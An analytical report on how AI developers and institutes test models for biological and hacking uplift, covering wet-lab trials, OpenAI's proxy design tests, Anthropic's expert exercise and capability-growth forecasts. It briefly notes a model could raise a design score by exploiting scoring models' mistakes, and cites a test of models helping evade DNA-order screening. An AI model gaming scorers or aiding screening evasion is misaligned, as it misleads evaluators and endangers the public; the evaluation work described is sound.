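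### How much uplift would be too much?

Active Site designed its trial to find out whether AI helps beginners. For early warning, it is more useful to know whether the trial can rule out a dangerous amount of help. The most important number is therefore the upper end of the interval around the estimated effect, and someone has to decide in advance what value would be too high.

The pooled analysis suggests that mid-2025 models probably did not make beginners more than 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. This is reassuring if only a fivefold increase would be concerning, but not if a doubling would be.

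Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers one way to think about the level of uplift. Its forecasters, who included biology experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The same kinds of forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, so they overestimated both the beginners' success and the benefit of AI. Their forecast about outbreaks is much harder to check.

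Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, defined in advance what would count as a "material" improvement. They recruited 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper, with or without an unreleased AI model. Experts graded each plan several times without knowing which plans had involved AI. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the marking scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to improve an existing plan.

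The biological plans showed no material uplift, even though experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of cases. Only the radiological plans met the standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a follow-up test the model no longer met the standard.

Setting the rule beforehand is an advance, because nobody could adjust it to suit the results. But the rule is better at preventing false alarms than at catching modest effects. A model that improved plans by 8% of the scale would pass, as would one that helped people start a plan but not revise it. The experts also could only estimate whether a plan would work, and the Active Site trial shows that such estimates can be far from what happens in the lab.

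### Results that arrive late

The Active Site trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its results came out on 18 February 2026. OpenAI released Astra to the public in September 2026. No laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the best evidence about physical work concerns models that are now well over a year old.

The trial's most reassuring finding may also be the first to become outdated. It should hold up fairly well as models improve if beginners failed mainly because they lacked manual skill. But the reanalysis suggests that bad advice from the models was at least part of the problem, so the result could change within a year.

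Faster trials are difficult to run. Gupta and colleagues cite Paskov and colleagues at RAND, who identify recruitment, realism and statistical power as central challenges. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to a trial that didn't need a laboratory, and 527 took part. More realistic trials usually take longer, and longer trials can include fewer people, which makes their results less precise.

One response is to measure partial progress, meaning whether someone starts a task and how far they get. These measures are available within days and differ between people even when almost nobody finishes. A trial of one easier task could also be shorter, but it would still need to be fairly large. By the same formula as before, it would need about 215 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference like the one Active Site saw in growing cells. Partial progress can also mislead. In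 Active Site's trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps but had fewer people who finished the core sequence.

Researchers can also use old trials to test new models. Once they know where beginners received bad advice, they can give each new model the same problems and see whether its advice is better. This takes days and needs no volunteers, so a developer could do it before release. It can't show what a beginner would do with the better advice, or whether they would run into a new problem at the next step.

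Repeating the full trial would be slower but would answer those questions. With the same tasks and a new comparison group each time, researchers could see how much laboratory success changes as models' written test scores rise. Only one large trial currently connects the two. A second would probably also report on models that developers had already replaced, but it would give testers a much better idea of how the next jump in test scores would affect a beginner's success in the laboratory.

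## Testing for help with new biological threats

The biology tests and trials described so far mostly concern known threats. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2 mainly concern help for experts with new ones, and testers have much less evidence about that kind of help.

### Why nobody can test this directly

When a model gives advice about a known threat, testers can compare the advice with established science, or have volunteers try similar work with harmless materials. A design for a new threat has no established results to compare it with, and the only sure way to find out whether it works is to make it, which no responsible tester would do.

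Testers can ask experts to judge a design on paper, but the experts must be able to tell a new and workable idea from one that is old, trivial or impossible. Few people can do this for the most dangerous parts of biology. Even they will often be wrong about which experiments would succeed, which is why biologists need to run them.

The results are also hard to share. Testers can publish a software flaw once its makers have fixed it, but a dangerous biological idea usually has no equivalent fix. OpenAI had experts look for such ideas in GPT-6.2 Astra and kept the findings secret because publishing them could draw attention to harmful insights, according to a system card passage that Turner quotes. That was probably right, but it means outsiders see OpenAI's conclusion without the evidence behind it.

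OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with these problems differently. OpenAI relies mainly on harmless prediction tasks that need some of the same skills as designing a new threat. Anthropic gives teams of experts a model and a difficult project, then has graders mark their reports.

### OpenAI's stand-in tests

OpenAI used four design tests to decide whether the first Astra had reached Critical in biology. In each, the model has to predict the results of an experiment that a laboratory has already done. Three of the tests are new and use unpublished data, so OpenAI says the model can't have memorised the answers or found them online. OpenAI doesn't make this claim about the fourth test, which is older and covers viral shells. The model can search the web while taking it.

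| Test | What the model has to predict | Astra's best score | Provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral shell packaging | How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy package their genetic cargo | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Protein function | How single changes to a human protein affect its activity | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Virus cell entry | How readily proteins from three bat coronaviruses let a virus into cells, for 35 mammals' versions of a receptor | 0.45 | 0.75 |
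| Virus evolution (lower is better) | Which mutations will appear next in viruses that infect bacteria, and in small rings of DNA evolving with them | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra was not Critical in biology. The scores for cell entry and evolution come from a helpful-only version of the model, so refusals don't explain why they are low. The ordinary version did slightly worse on both, scoring 0.42 on cell entry and 13.13 on evolution.

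The tests measure different things, so their scores are not comparable with each other. The packaging score measures how well the model ranks 1,100 variants after seeing results for 5,000 others. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one would score about 0. A simple method based on ESM-2, an openly available AI model of proteins, scores 0.288, so Astra's score is about three quarters of the way from that method's score to the threshold.

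In the protein test, the model is given measurements for about half of 411 variants and predicts the rest. A score of 0.40 means its predictions account for roughly 40% of the variation in the results. Its typical error is about 77% as large as if it had guessed the average every time. At the passing threshold of 0.60, the error would still be 63% as large.

The gap is widest in the evolution test, although the logarithmic scale makes it look smaller. The experiment lasted 30 days, with daily sequencing. At each checkpoint, the model is given all the data up to that day and estimates how likely each possible mutation is to appear later. If the score is an average per mutation and uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 9.40 means that the mutations that did appear were given a typical probability of about 1 in 12,000. Astra's score corresponds to about 1 in 290,000, which is 24 times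 lower.

Astra improved on Sol much less here than in hacking. Sol scored 0.529 on packaging and 0.43 on cell entry, almost the same as Astra. On protein function, Astra scored 0.40 and Sol scored 0.30, but the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35. Because two versions of the same model differed by 0.05, a gain of 0.10 over the previous model is not very large.

### What the predictions can and can't show

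None of these tasks is dangerous in itself. The protein is not a biological threat, the evolving viruses infect bacteria, and the cell entry experiment used altered viruses that could not reproduce. That experiment also measured what existing viral proteins do, without adding new mutations.

OpenAI argues that designing something new is harder than making these predictions. In the protein test, for example, the model gets half the answers and a fixed question, while a designer starts with neither. A model that does badly at the predictions will probably do badly at design too.

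This is a good argument only if the harder task depends on the easier one. A model might instead help an expert by finding a connection between two areas of research, which doesn't require predicting the effects of individual mutations. OpenAI lists creative ideas as a separate obstacle to reaching Critical, and says it is working to cover other routes to harm.

A model that predicts poorly can also help someone with a good laboratory. OpenAI describes several of these skills as ways to reduce trial and error. A state programme with automated equipment may keep testing through 20 failed suggestions and reach a 21st that works, where a lone researcher may have given up. Low scores are therefore less reassuring about the best-equipped attackers, who are among those the Critical and CB-2 thresholds are meant to cover.

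Two older design tests had worse problems, and OpenAI reported their results for the last time with Astra. One asked models to pick the protein that binds to its target from five similar candidates. Astra scored 0%, against a threshold of 30%, but OpenAI retired the test partly because a clue to the answer had leaked into it.

The other test had models design DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to strongly. Astra beat a freely available design program 11% of the time, far below the 90% threshold. However, other AI models scored the designs by predicting binding, and nobody checked the designs in a laboratory, so a model could have raised its score by learning to exploit the scoring models' mistakes. The new tests avoid this problem because their answers come from real experiments.

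### How OpenAI chose the thresholds

The thresholds for OpenAI's design tests rest mostly on opinion, while those for its laboratory questions come from experts' scores. OpenAI set the packaging threshold using guidance from its own and outside experts. It set the thresholds for the three new tests using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the evolution threshold, it also used other runs of the experiment to calculate how well someone could predict mutations just by knowing where they tend to recur.

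The survey included only fourteen experts, though a larger one might not have helped much. The experts had to say what score on a harmless prediction task would suggest that a model could help create a new threat. No one has data connecting these scores to that ability, so even an expert who understands the experiment perfectly has to guess. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, says that setting them is difficult, and expects to change them.

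If OpenAI had set the packaging threshold at 0.50 instead of 0.60, both Astra and Sol would have crossed it. The other results depend less on the exact thresholds. The protein threshold would have to fall from 0.60 to 0.40 before Astra reached it, and the cell entry threshold from 0.75 to 0.45. Astra would therefore still have missed most of the thresholds even if OpenAI had made a fairly large error in setting them. The more serious worry is that the tests may measure the wrong skills.

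The datasets are also small. The cell entry test involves only three viruses, so a model that happened to have learned a lot about one of them could score much higher. OpenAI says it is working with outside specialists to refresh the data. This will have to continue, because a dataset stops being secret once the scientists publish their results.

OpenAI has kept using the four tests, including on its life-science model, GPT-Rosalind-6. That model is an obvious one to test, since drug researchers would want it largely to predict experiments better.

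### Testing for new ideas

The system card for GPT-6.2, published in November 2026, adds some exploratory tests that come closer to measuring scientific creativity. One of them, Bio-Probe, tests how well a model can choose which experiments to try. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. A researcher who could do this well would waste less time on ideas that fail.

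Twenty-one results can reveal only large differences between models. If each result counted as one right or wrong answer, a model that was right 70% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50%, the average score for guessing, to 90% on a set of this size.

EUREKA-Bench requires the model to invent a new method for a prediction problem in biology, such as how stable a protein will be. OpenAI scores the method's accuracy and novelty separately, which is sensible because a model can easily be original by doing something useless, or accurate by copying a standard method. But someone still has to decide what counts as new. The inventions are also computer programs for solving well-defined problems, whereas an attacker looking for a new threat would first have to find the problem.

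In a more direct test, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its biology safeguards, in a secure setting, and try to draw out sensitive, non-public information about existing and new threats. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for a dangerous idea to pursue. According to Turner, who quotes the card, they found that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and has trouble combining known concepts into new threats.

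The verdict is useful because these experts looked for what OpenAI is worried about, instead of a harmless substitute. But there were only two of them, and simple prompts are a weak form of elicitation. They also imitated a beginner, whereas Critical is partly about helping experts. An expert would ask better questions, reject bad answers and push the model towards the promising ones. The exercise suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra won't produce a new threat for someone who asks vaguely for one, but it is much weaker evidence about what a skilled team could get from the model in a month.

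### Anthropic's exercise with expert teams

Anthropic's exercise includes skilled people. The company released Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations on 9 November 2026, alongside Fable 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with strong biology and hacking safeguards. Before the release, participants had 16 hours to work with the model's help on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Graders then marked their reports on several qualities, including feasibility.

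*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings from the system card. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the best report overall, but no report in the exercise so far, including those written with earlier models, has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September.

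These two results are compatible because they measure different things. If a working day is eight hours, the teams did in two days what graders thought would otherwise take 15. So the model may save an expert team a great deal of time even though the plan it helps produce is still unlikely to work. The graders' estimate of the time needed without the model nearly doubled between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but no report scored above 3 out of 10.

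The estimate of time saved is fairly uncertain. No second group did the same work without AI, so the 15 days are the graders' opinion. The figure could also rise because the newer model writes longer or more elaborate reports, which would take longer to reproduce even if the extra material had little value. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario, but finishing a report is much easier than producing a workable plan.

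The feasibility score is probably more informative, because the experts could use their own judgement and still didn't do well. But 16 hours is very short, and a real programme could spend months discarding bad ideas, running small experiments and returning to the model with the results. Some teams also had serious trouble with the software around the model, which Anthropic notes was not necessarily caused by the model. Better software could improve the results even with the same model, which is a reason not to treat 3 out of 10 as an upper limit.

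### Why Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 below CB-2

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing scientific literature and at computational analysis but had "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and presented small variations on existing work as more original than they were. It was also bad at telling which technical details mattered.

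These weaknesses bear directly on CB-2. A team of recent PhDs can read papers and run software without a world-leading specialist, but it lacks somebody who knows which of ten plausible ideas deserves a year of work. A model that can't tell either would give the team more ideas without helping it choose among them.

Anthropic had reasoned similarly about its two previous models. In early September, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare expert talent. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1.

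Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would have changed its mind. He sees modest improvement in every area and thinks this step is unlikely to have been the one that mattered. But he expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, producing a sudden change, and he is not convinced that this kind of exercise would detect it in advance.

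That worry seems fair, because the model's poor judgement is reassuring only while it is hard to fix, and nobody knows how hard it is. Using a second model or cheap experiments to sort the model's ideas might be enough to fix it. Anthropic could test this by giving some teams more time and letting them build their own tools. A sharp rise in those teams' feasibility scores would be an early sign that the weakness is easy to get around.

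Average scores can miss such a change too. OpenAI reports an example from SecureBio, which tested whether models could help someone get past the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. The first Astra's helpful-only version averaged 0.728, almost the same as Sol's 0.726. But one of its responses was the first that SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both test criteria. SecureBio's experts doubted that the response would be efficient or reliable in practice. Still, an attacker needs only one good answer, so testers should look at the best response as well as the average.

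### Biological design tools

The models in these exercises are general-purpose models, built by large companies that test them before release. Biological design tools, by contrast, are AI models trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. Many are small enough to run on modest equipment, and university groups often publish them openly so that other scientists can check and extend their work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies cover their own models, so a university laboratory could release a powerful new design tool that no one has tested for dangerous abilities.

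In December 2026 RAND published *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026), which proposes an "if-then" plan. The plan identifies hazardous capabilities that a tool might develop, sets a risk threshold for each, and links it to a response from policymakers. Some of the responses are preparations that governments can make before a tool reaches the threshold. According to Lee et al., no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these capabilities, and current rules can't respond to such advances quickly enough.

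Like the companies' capability thresholds, this lets people agree on what to do before a particular release is at stake. It is also more precise than a rule that treats every biological AI tool alike. Such a rule would burden a lot of harmless research by treating a tool for predicting crop yields the same as one for designing viral proteins, though their risks are very different.

A company framework depends on a company to carry it out, but a professor with two graduate students has no testing department and may not know which abilities would worry a biosecurity expert. Somebody else would have to run the tests, perhaps a government institute or the research funder. The tests would have to happen before publication, because nobody can withdraw an open tool once people have downloaded it.

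The tests themselves might be easier to find. OpenAI's packaging test already includes a simple method based on ESM-2 for comparison, so it scores Astra and a design tool on the same scale. Testers could run new tools on the same unpublished data they use for general models. They would need to keep the data from the tools' makers and, like OpenAI, would have trouble deciding what score is too high.

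### Who can use the tools?

One can reasonably argue that design tools add little danger on their own. The user has to know which tool suits the problem, get the software running, prepare the data and recognise when the output is nonsense. Then someone has to make the molecule and test it. Most people with all these skills are scientists who could do a good deal without the tool, and a beginner who downloads one won't know how to use it.

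General AI agents weaken the first half of this argument. Much of what makes these tools awkward to use is having to write software, read the instructions and fix errors, and an agent can do all three. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT test, agents try to rebuild biological AI models from the papers that describe them. OpenAI reports that the helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, compared with 69% for Sol. If an agent can rebuild a tool from a description, keeping the code private is a weaker safeguard than it used to be. In a separate SecureBio task, the two versions of Astra it tested were the first models to produce designable proteins within the limits on time and computing.

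General models may not always need a separate tool to design proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the models could design proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. Drug researchers want proteins that bind to a target, and such binding is far from causing disease. But the result means that companies' tests of general models will now cover some abilities that only specialised tools used to have.

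This need not conflict with Astra's 0% on the retired test of picking out proteins that bind, because the tasks are different. The leaked clue should, if anything, have made the retired test easier, but the model still had to know which of five very similar candidates was real, and all five already looked good to a standard prediction program. A designer can propose many proteins and use laboratory tests to find the ones that work. For the same reason, poor predictions are less of an obstacle to someone with plenty of laboratory capacity.

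Being able to run a tool also doesn't guarantee good results. In OpenAI's evolution test, Astra had access to models from three well-known families of biological AI tools, ESM, Evo and Boltz, and still missed the threshold by a wide margin. The second half of the argument, that somebody has to make and test the molecule, still holds, at least for beginners.

So agents have probably made design tools available to more people without yet making those people very good at design. That could change without a new general model. A company testing an agent before release can give it only the tools that exist at the time. If a university publishes a much better tool six months later, every agent that can run it becomes more capable, and the result in the system card is out of date. Companies would have to repeat their design tests when important new tools appear, as well as when they release new models.

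## Measuring how fast capabilities grow

Testers who give the same tasks to each new model can measure how quickly scores are rising and estimate when models will reach a worrying level. That could give a developer time to improve its security, or a government time to warn hospitals and power companies, before a dangerous model exists.

Forecasting when models will reach a capability threshold only works if the measure keeps rising as models improve and the growth is steady enough to project forward. The threshold also has to be on the same scale as the trend, which is a problem in practice. For example, OpenAI's Critical level for hacking refers to exploits for "many" well-protected systems, and no test score corresponds directly to that.

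### How to calculate a time horizon

Percentage scores track growth poorly because they stop at 100%. A time horizon instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long human experts take to do them. METR developed the usual method mainly for software tasks and describes it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses a geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For the other tasks it relies on experts' estimates or on times from its own quality checks. It then runs each model six times on every task. Models tend to succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

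P(T) = 1 / (1 + (T / H50)^b)

Here P(T) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time T, H50 is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and b controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose H50 is 60 minutes and b is 1. The model then has a 50% chance of success on an hour-long task, 67% on a 30-minute task and 80% on a 15-minute task. Its 50% horizon is an hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, so a horizon is hard to interpret without the success rate.

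The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would have been very reliable for an attacker whose problem was in the first group.

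### The institute's doubling times

If horizons grow exponentially, they follow a simple formula:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the horizon's doubling time.

AISI applies this method to its short, self-contained hacking tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports the horizon at 80% success. It also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps results comparable over the years but understates what the newest models can do.

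In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024, when models that reason step by step before answering first appeared. Growth probably sped up, but the two figures are not perfectly comparable. AISI's trends report, which gave 8 months as an upper bound, used results going back to early 2023 and relied on expert estimates of task length.

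Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell from two models released at about the same time whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. After an isolated jump, later models would improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, whereas in a faster trend their lead over the old trend would keep growing.

### A worked example

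AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes. For a model to succeed as often on eight-hour tasks, which are 30 times as long, that task length would have to double about 4.9 times, since 2^4.9 is about 30.

At 8 months per doubling, that takes 39 months, until the end of 2028. At 4.7 months per doubling, it takes 23 months, until August 2027. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release. For the eight-month mark, the formula predicts a horizon of 32 minutes at the slower rate and 52 minutes at the faster one.

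This is only an illustration, and it exaggerates the forecast's error. The formula should start from the fitted line for the best models, but the illustration starts from Sonnet 4.5, a single model that was probably below that line. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes Sonnet 4.5 as behind the best models of its time in hacking.

Completing six tasks is also not the same as having a measured eight-hour horizon. Suppose a model could always do 80% of eight-hour hacking tasks and never do the others. It would still complete all six tasks in a random sample about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). A different six tasks could have produced a noticeably different result.

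AISI adds that it has only a few human times for these six tasks, and that other experts might have been faster or slower. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so the test can't show where Mythos Preview would start to fail. These problems affect the newest models most. The estimated doubling time before Mythos Preview was fairly robust, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

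### How well other estimates agree

Other researchers have applied METR's method to hacking tasks. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, combined five sets of tests and found a doubling time of about 5 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a later study in which Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten professional security experts.

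| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Hacking | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 months since 2024 |
| METR's results, as calculated by AISI | Software | 80% | 4.2 months since late 2024 |

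Estimates of the growth rate in recent years are fairly close, considering that the teams used different tasks. Estimates of the horizon itself, the length of task that models can do, differ much more. Peters found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models in June 2025, while AISI's trends report put it at more than an hour by the middle of that year. Peters gave the models only one attempt at each task, which may explain some of the gap. The growth rate seems better established than the horizon, and forecasting when models will reach a fixed horizon requires both.

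Even the measured growth rate depends on the test. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, its capability estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. This made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed.

The measured growth rate also depends partly on how much computing testers let models use. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper when models could process 20 times as much text per task. A trend that much steeper has a doubling time three eighths shorter, for example 2.9 months instead of 4.7.

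These figures are also averages over many tasks. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A doubling of the horizon therefore doesn't mean that every hacking skill has improved. If a threshold depends on one skill, testers need to track that skill separately.

The most capable models are now too good for this kind of measurement. METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the growth rate METR has recently measured. A single estimate this uncertain is weak evidence about whether growth is speeding up.

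The problem persists. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR tracks for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to design them and pay experts to spend days on each one, and models may soon become too capable for those tasks to measure.

### Epoch AI's combined index

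Researchers can also keep measuring a trend by combining many tests and adding new ones as old ones become too easy. Epoch AI's June 2026 index of hacking tests works this way. It uses all the scores together to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each test is, so it can compare models that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

Harder tests such as ExploitBench can distinguish between strong models that all score near the maximum on an older test. The older test is still useful for comparing weaker models, which might all score close to zero on the harder one.

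Epoch AI also adjusted for tests on which a perfect score is impossible. For ExploitGym, where perhaps a third of the tasks are impossible, it treated 65% of the 898 flaws, or about 584, as full marks. A model that exploited 292 flaws would get 50% instead of 33%. Without this correction, a model close to the real limit would seem to have plenty of room to improve. The exact limit made little difference to the results, as long as it was at least 50%.

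On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. It reached a score in April that the trend would have predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months. Both models were probably ahead of the trend, but the size of the gap between them is less certain.

The size of the jump depends on which tests are in the index. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and an Anthropic test on smart contracts (programs that control digital money). Most of the tests measure how well a model builds exploits, so the index could miss a jump in finding flaws or avoiding detection. Epoch AI also had to leave out Mythos Preview's success on the Cooling Tower range because AISI had not published its average score.

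A point on the index doesn't correspond to anything an attacker could do, whereas an eight-hour horizon at least describes a kind of task. The index is good for noticing that a model is more capable than expected by its release date, but someone still has to work out whether that model is dangerous.

### Forecasting a model before testing it

Extending a trend is the simplest kind of forecast, but it assumes that the next model will be typical. Forecasters can do better if they know something about the model itself.

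If some of a model's scores are already available, forecasters can use them to predict the others. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared 19 models' general scores with their METR time horizons and predicted a horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos. The relationship was extremely close for the 14 newest models, but fitting past results is easier than predicting the next one. METR later tested an early version of Mythos Preview but warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the prediction is hard to check. The method is cheap and quick, but it works only once the model exists.

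In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues recommended predicting a planned model's capabilities from smaller models, because this could give a warning before the main training run starts. A developer trains several small models with increasing amounts of computing power, plots their scores, and extends the line to the size of the planned model. This works best for scores that improve gradually, and the success rate for whole attacks may not improve that way.

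The attack in AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps. If a model has the same chance of success at each step and can't recover from a failure, it finishes about 3% of the time when that chance is 90%, and 52% of the time when it is 98%. A developer who looked only at completed attacks would see almost no successes in the smaller models and then a sudden jump. This calculation is simplified, since real models can often recover from mistakes, but it is a good reason to forecast the success rate on individual steps as well as on the whole attack.

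Training compute alone is a weaker guide. Two models trained with the same compute can differ in capability because one had better data or training methods. Developers may also improve a model after the main training run or give it better tools, and the smaller models used to make the forecast may not have had these improvements. Forecasts based on compute are probably most useful within one company, where methods change less from one model to the next.

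Testers may also be able to predict the results of an expensive test from a cheaper one. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found that performance on cyber ranges rose steadily each time the computing used during the attack was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. AISI is now developing ways to forecast the results of large runs from smaller ones, which would save money and time but would not predict how models that have yet to be trained will perform.

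Experts can take all of this into account, as well as information that formulas leave out, such as rumours about a new training method, but their record is mixed. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She deliberately chose a forecast above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative, although she did not take the exact 12-hour figure literally.

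AISI had a similar surprise with its Zero Energy range (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). In biology, forecasters made the opposite mistake by expecting AI to help beginners in the Active Site laboratory trial far more than it did. Experts may have overestimated how easily a model's knowledge turns into physical work and underestimated how fast models improve at tasks they can do entirely on a computer.

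### Testing at fixed steps with a safety margin

A developer who doesn't trust any forecast can test at regular intervals and set the alarm below the real threshold. The safety margin between the two has to cover the growth that could happen before the next test and during the time needed to respond.

Suppose the threshold is an eight-hour horizon and the developer tests every six months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, between tests, so the alarm should go off at a horizon of about 3.3 hours. If the next model might also be 7 months ahead of trend, as Mythos Preview was on Epoch AI's index, the margin has to cover 13 months of growth, a factor of 6.8, and the alarm has to go off at about 70 minutes.

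A margin this wide is expensive. If growth then slowed to one doubling every 8 months, models would take another 22 months to reach the threshold, and the developer would be paying for extra security or restricting customers throughout. People would also be tempted to ignore the next alarm. Testing monthly would reduce the growth between tests to about 16%, which allows a smaller margin. But more frequent testing doesn't protect against a single model that is far better than the last one, or shorten the time needed to respond.

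A developer could test each time training compute grows by a fixed factor, rather than at fixed dates. Tests would then become more frequent when training speeds up, but they could miss improvements that come from better methods. It might be better to run cheap automatic tests constantly and start the full set whenever those scores rise by a certain amount. The cheap tests would have to be hard enough to keep measuring progress, which testers now find difficult to achieve for hacking.

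The margin needed also depends on who has to prepare. A company can restrict its own model quickly, but thousands of organisations need much longer to update their software. Keeping the model's most dangerous functions from the public gives those organisations some extra time before open-weight models catch up. AISI describes this time as a window for defenders to prepare.

### Why biology has no comparable trend line

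AISI's trends report gives a doubling time for hacking but not for biology. It compares models' scores on biology questions with experts' scores and grades the models' laboratory protocols on a ten-point scale, but neither method measures task length.

Scores like these can show progress, but they can't keep doubling. On AISI's biology questions, models went from about 40% below the expert baseline in 2022 to about 60% above it in 2025. Because the experts scored 38%, even a perfect model would be only about 163% above them. As models approach a perfect score, their progress will seem to slow, even if their actual ability is growing as fast as before.

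Testers could try to build a time horizon for biology, but human time is a much worse guide to difficulty in biology than in hacking. A hacking task that takes an expert eight hours usually involves eight hours of thinking and trying things. A biology experiment may take two weeks because cells grow slowly, and most of that time requires no skill. An experienced virologist may also recognise in ten seconds a problem that a beginner would never solve. Testers would have to leave the waiting out of experts' times, and those times still wouldn't reflect the years the experts spent learning to recognise such problems.

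Laboratory tasks are also harder to mark. Testers can mark hundreds of hacking attempts automatically, but they can't repeat a laboratory project hundreds of times for every new model. METR has found similar exponential trends outside its main set of tasks, but the other areas AISI mentions, including mathematics and competitive programming, also involve tasks that a model can do on a computer.

Uplift trials come closer to measuring what matters, but each one gives only one data point. AISI found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. To measure a trend, AISI would need to repeat the trial with later models and similar volunteers. That trend would still only cover writing a protocol, and the laboratory trial found much less benefit when beginners had to do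 the lab work themselves.

Simulated laboratories, such as the one in the GPT-6.2 system card, may help because a computer can run the tests as often as necessary. Testers could create harmless workflows of many lengths, time experts on the parts that need judgement, and fit a curve as they do for hacking. They would then have to check some of the results in a real laboratory, because a model could get steadily better at the simulation without becoming more useful to someone doing physical laboratory work.

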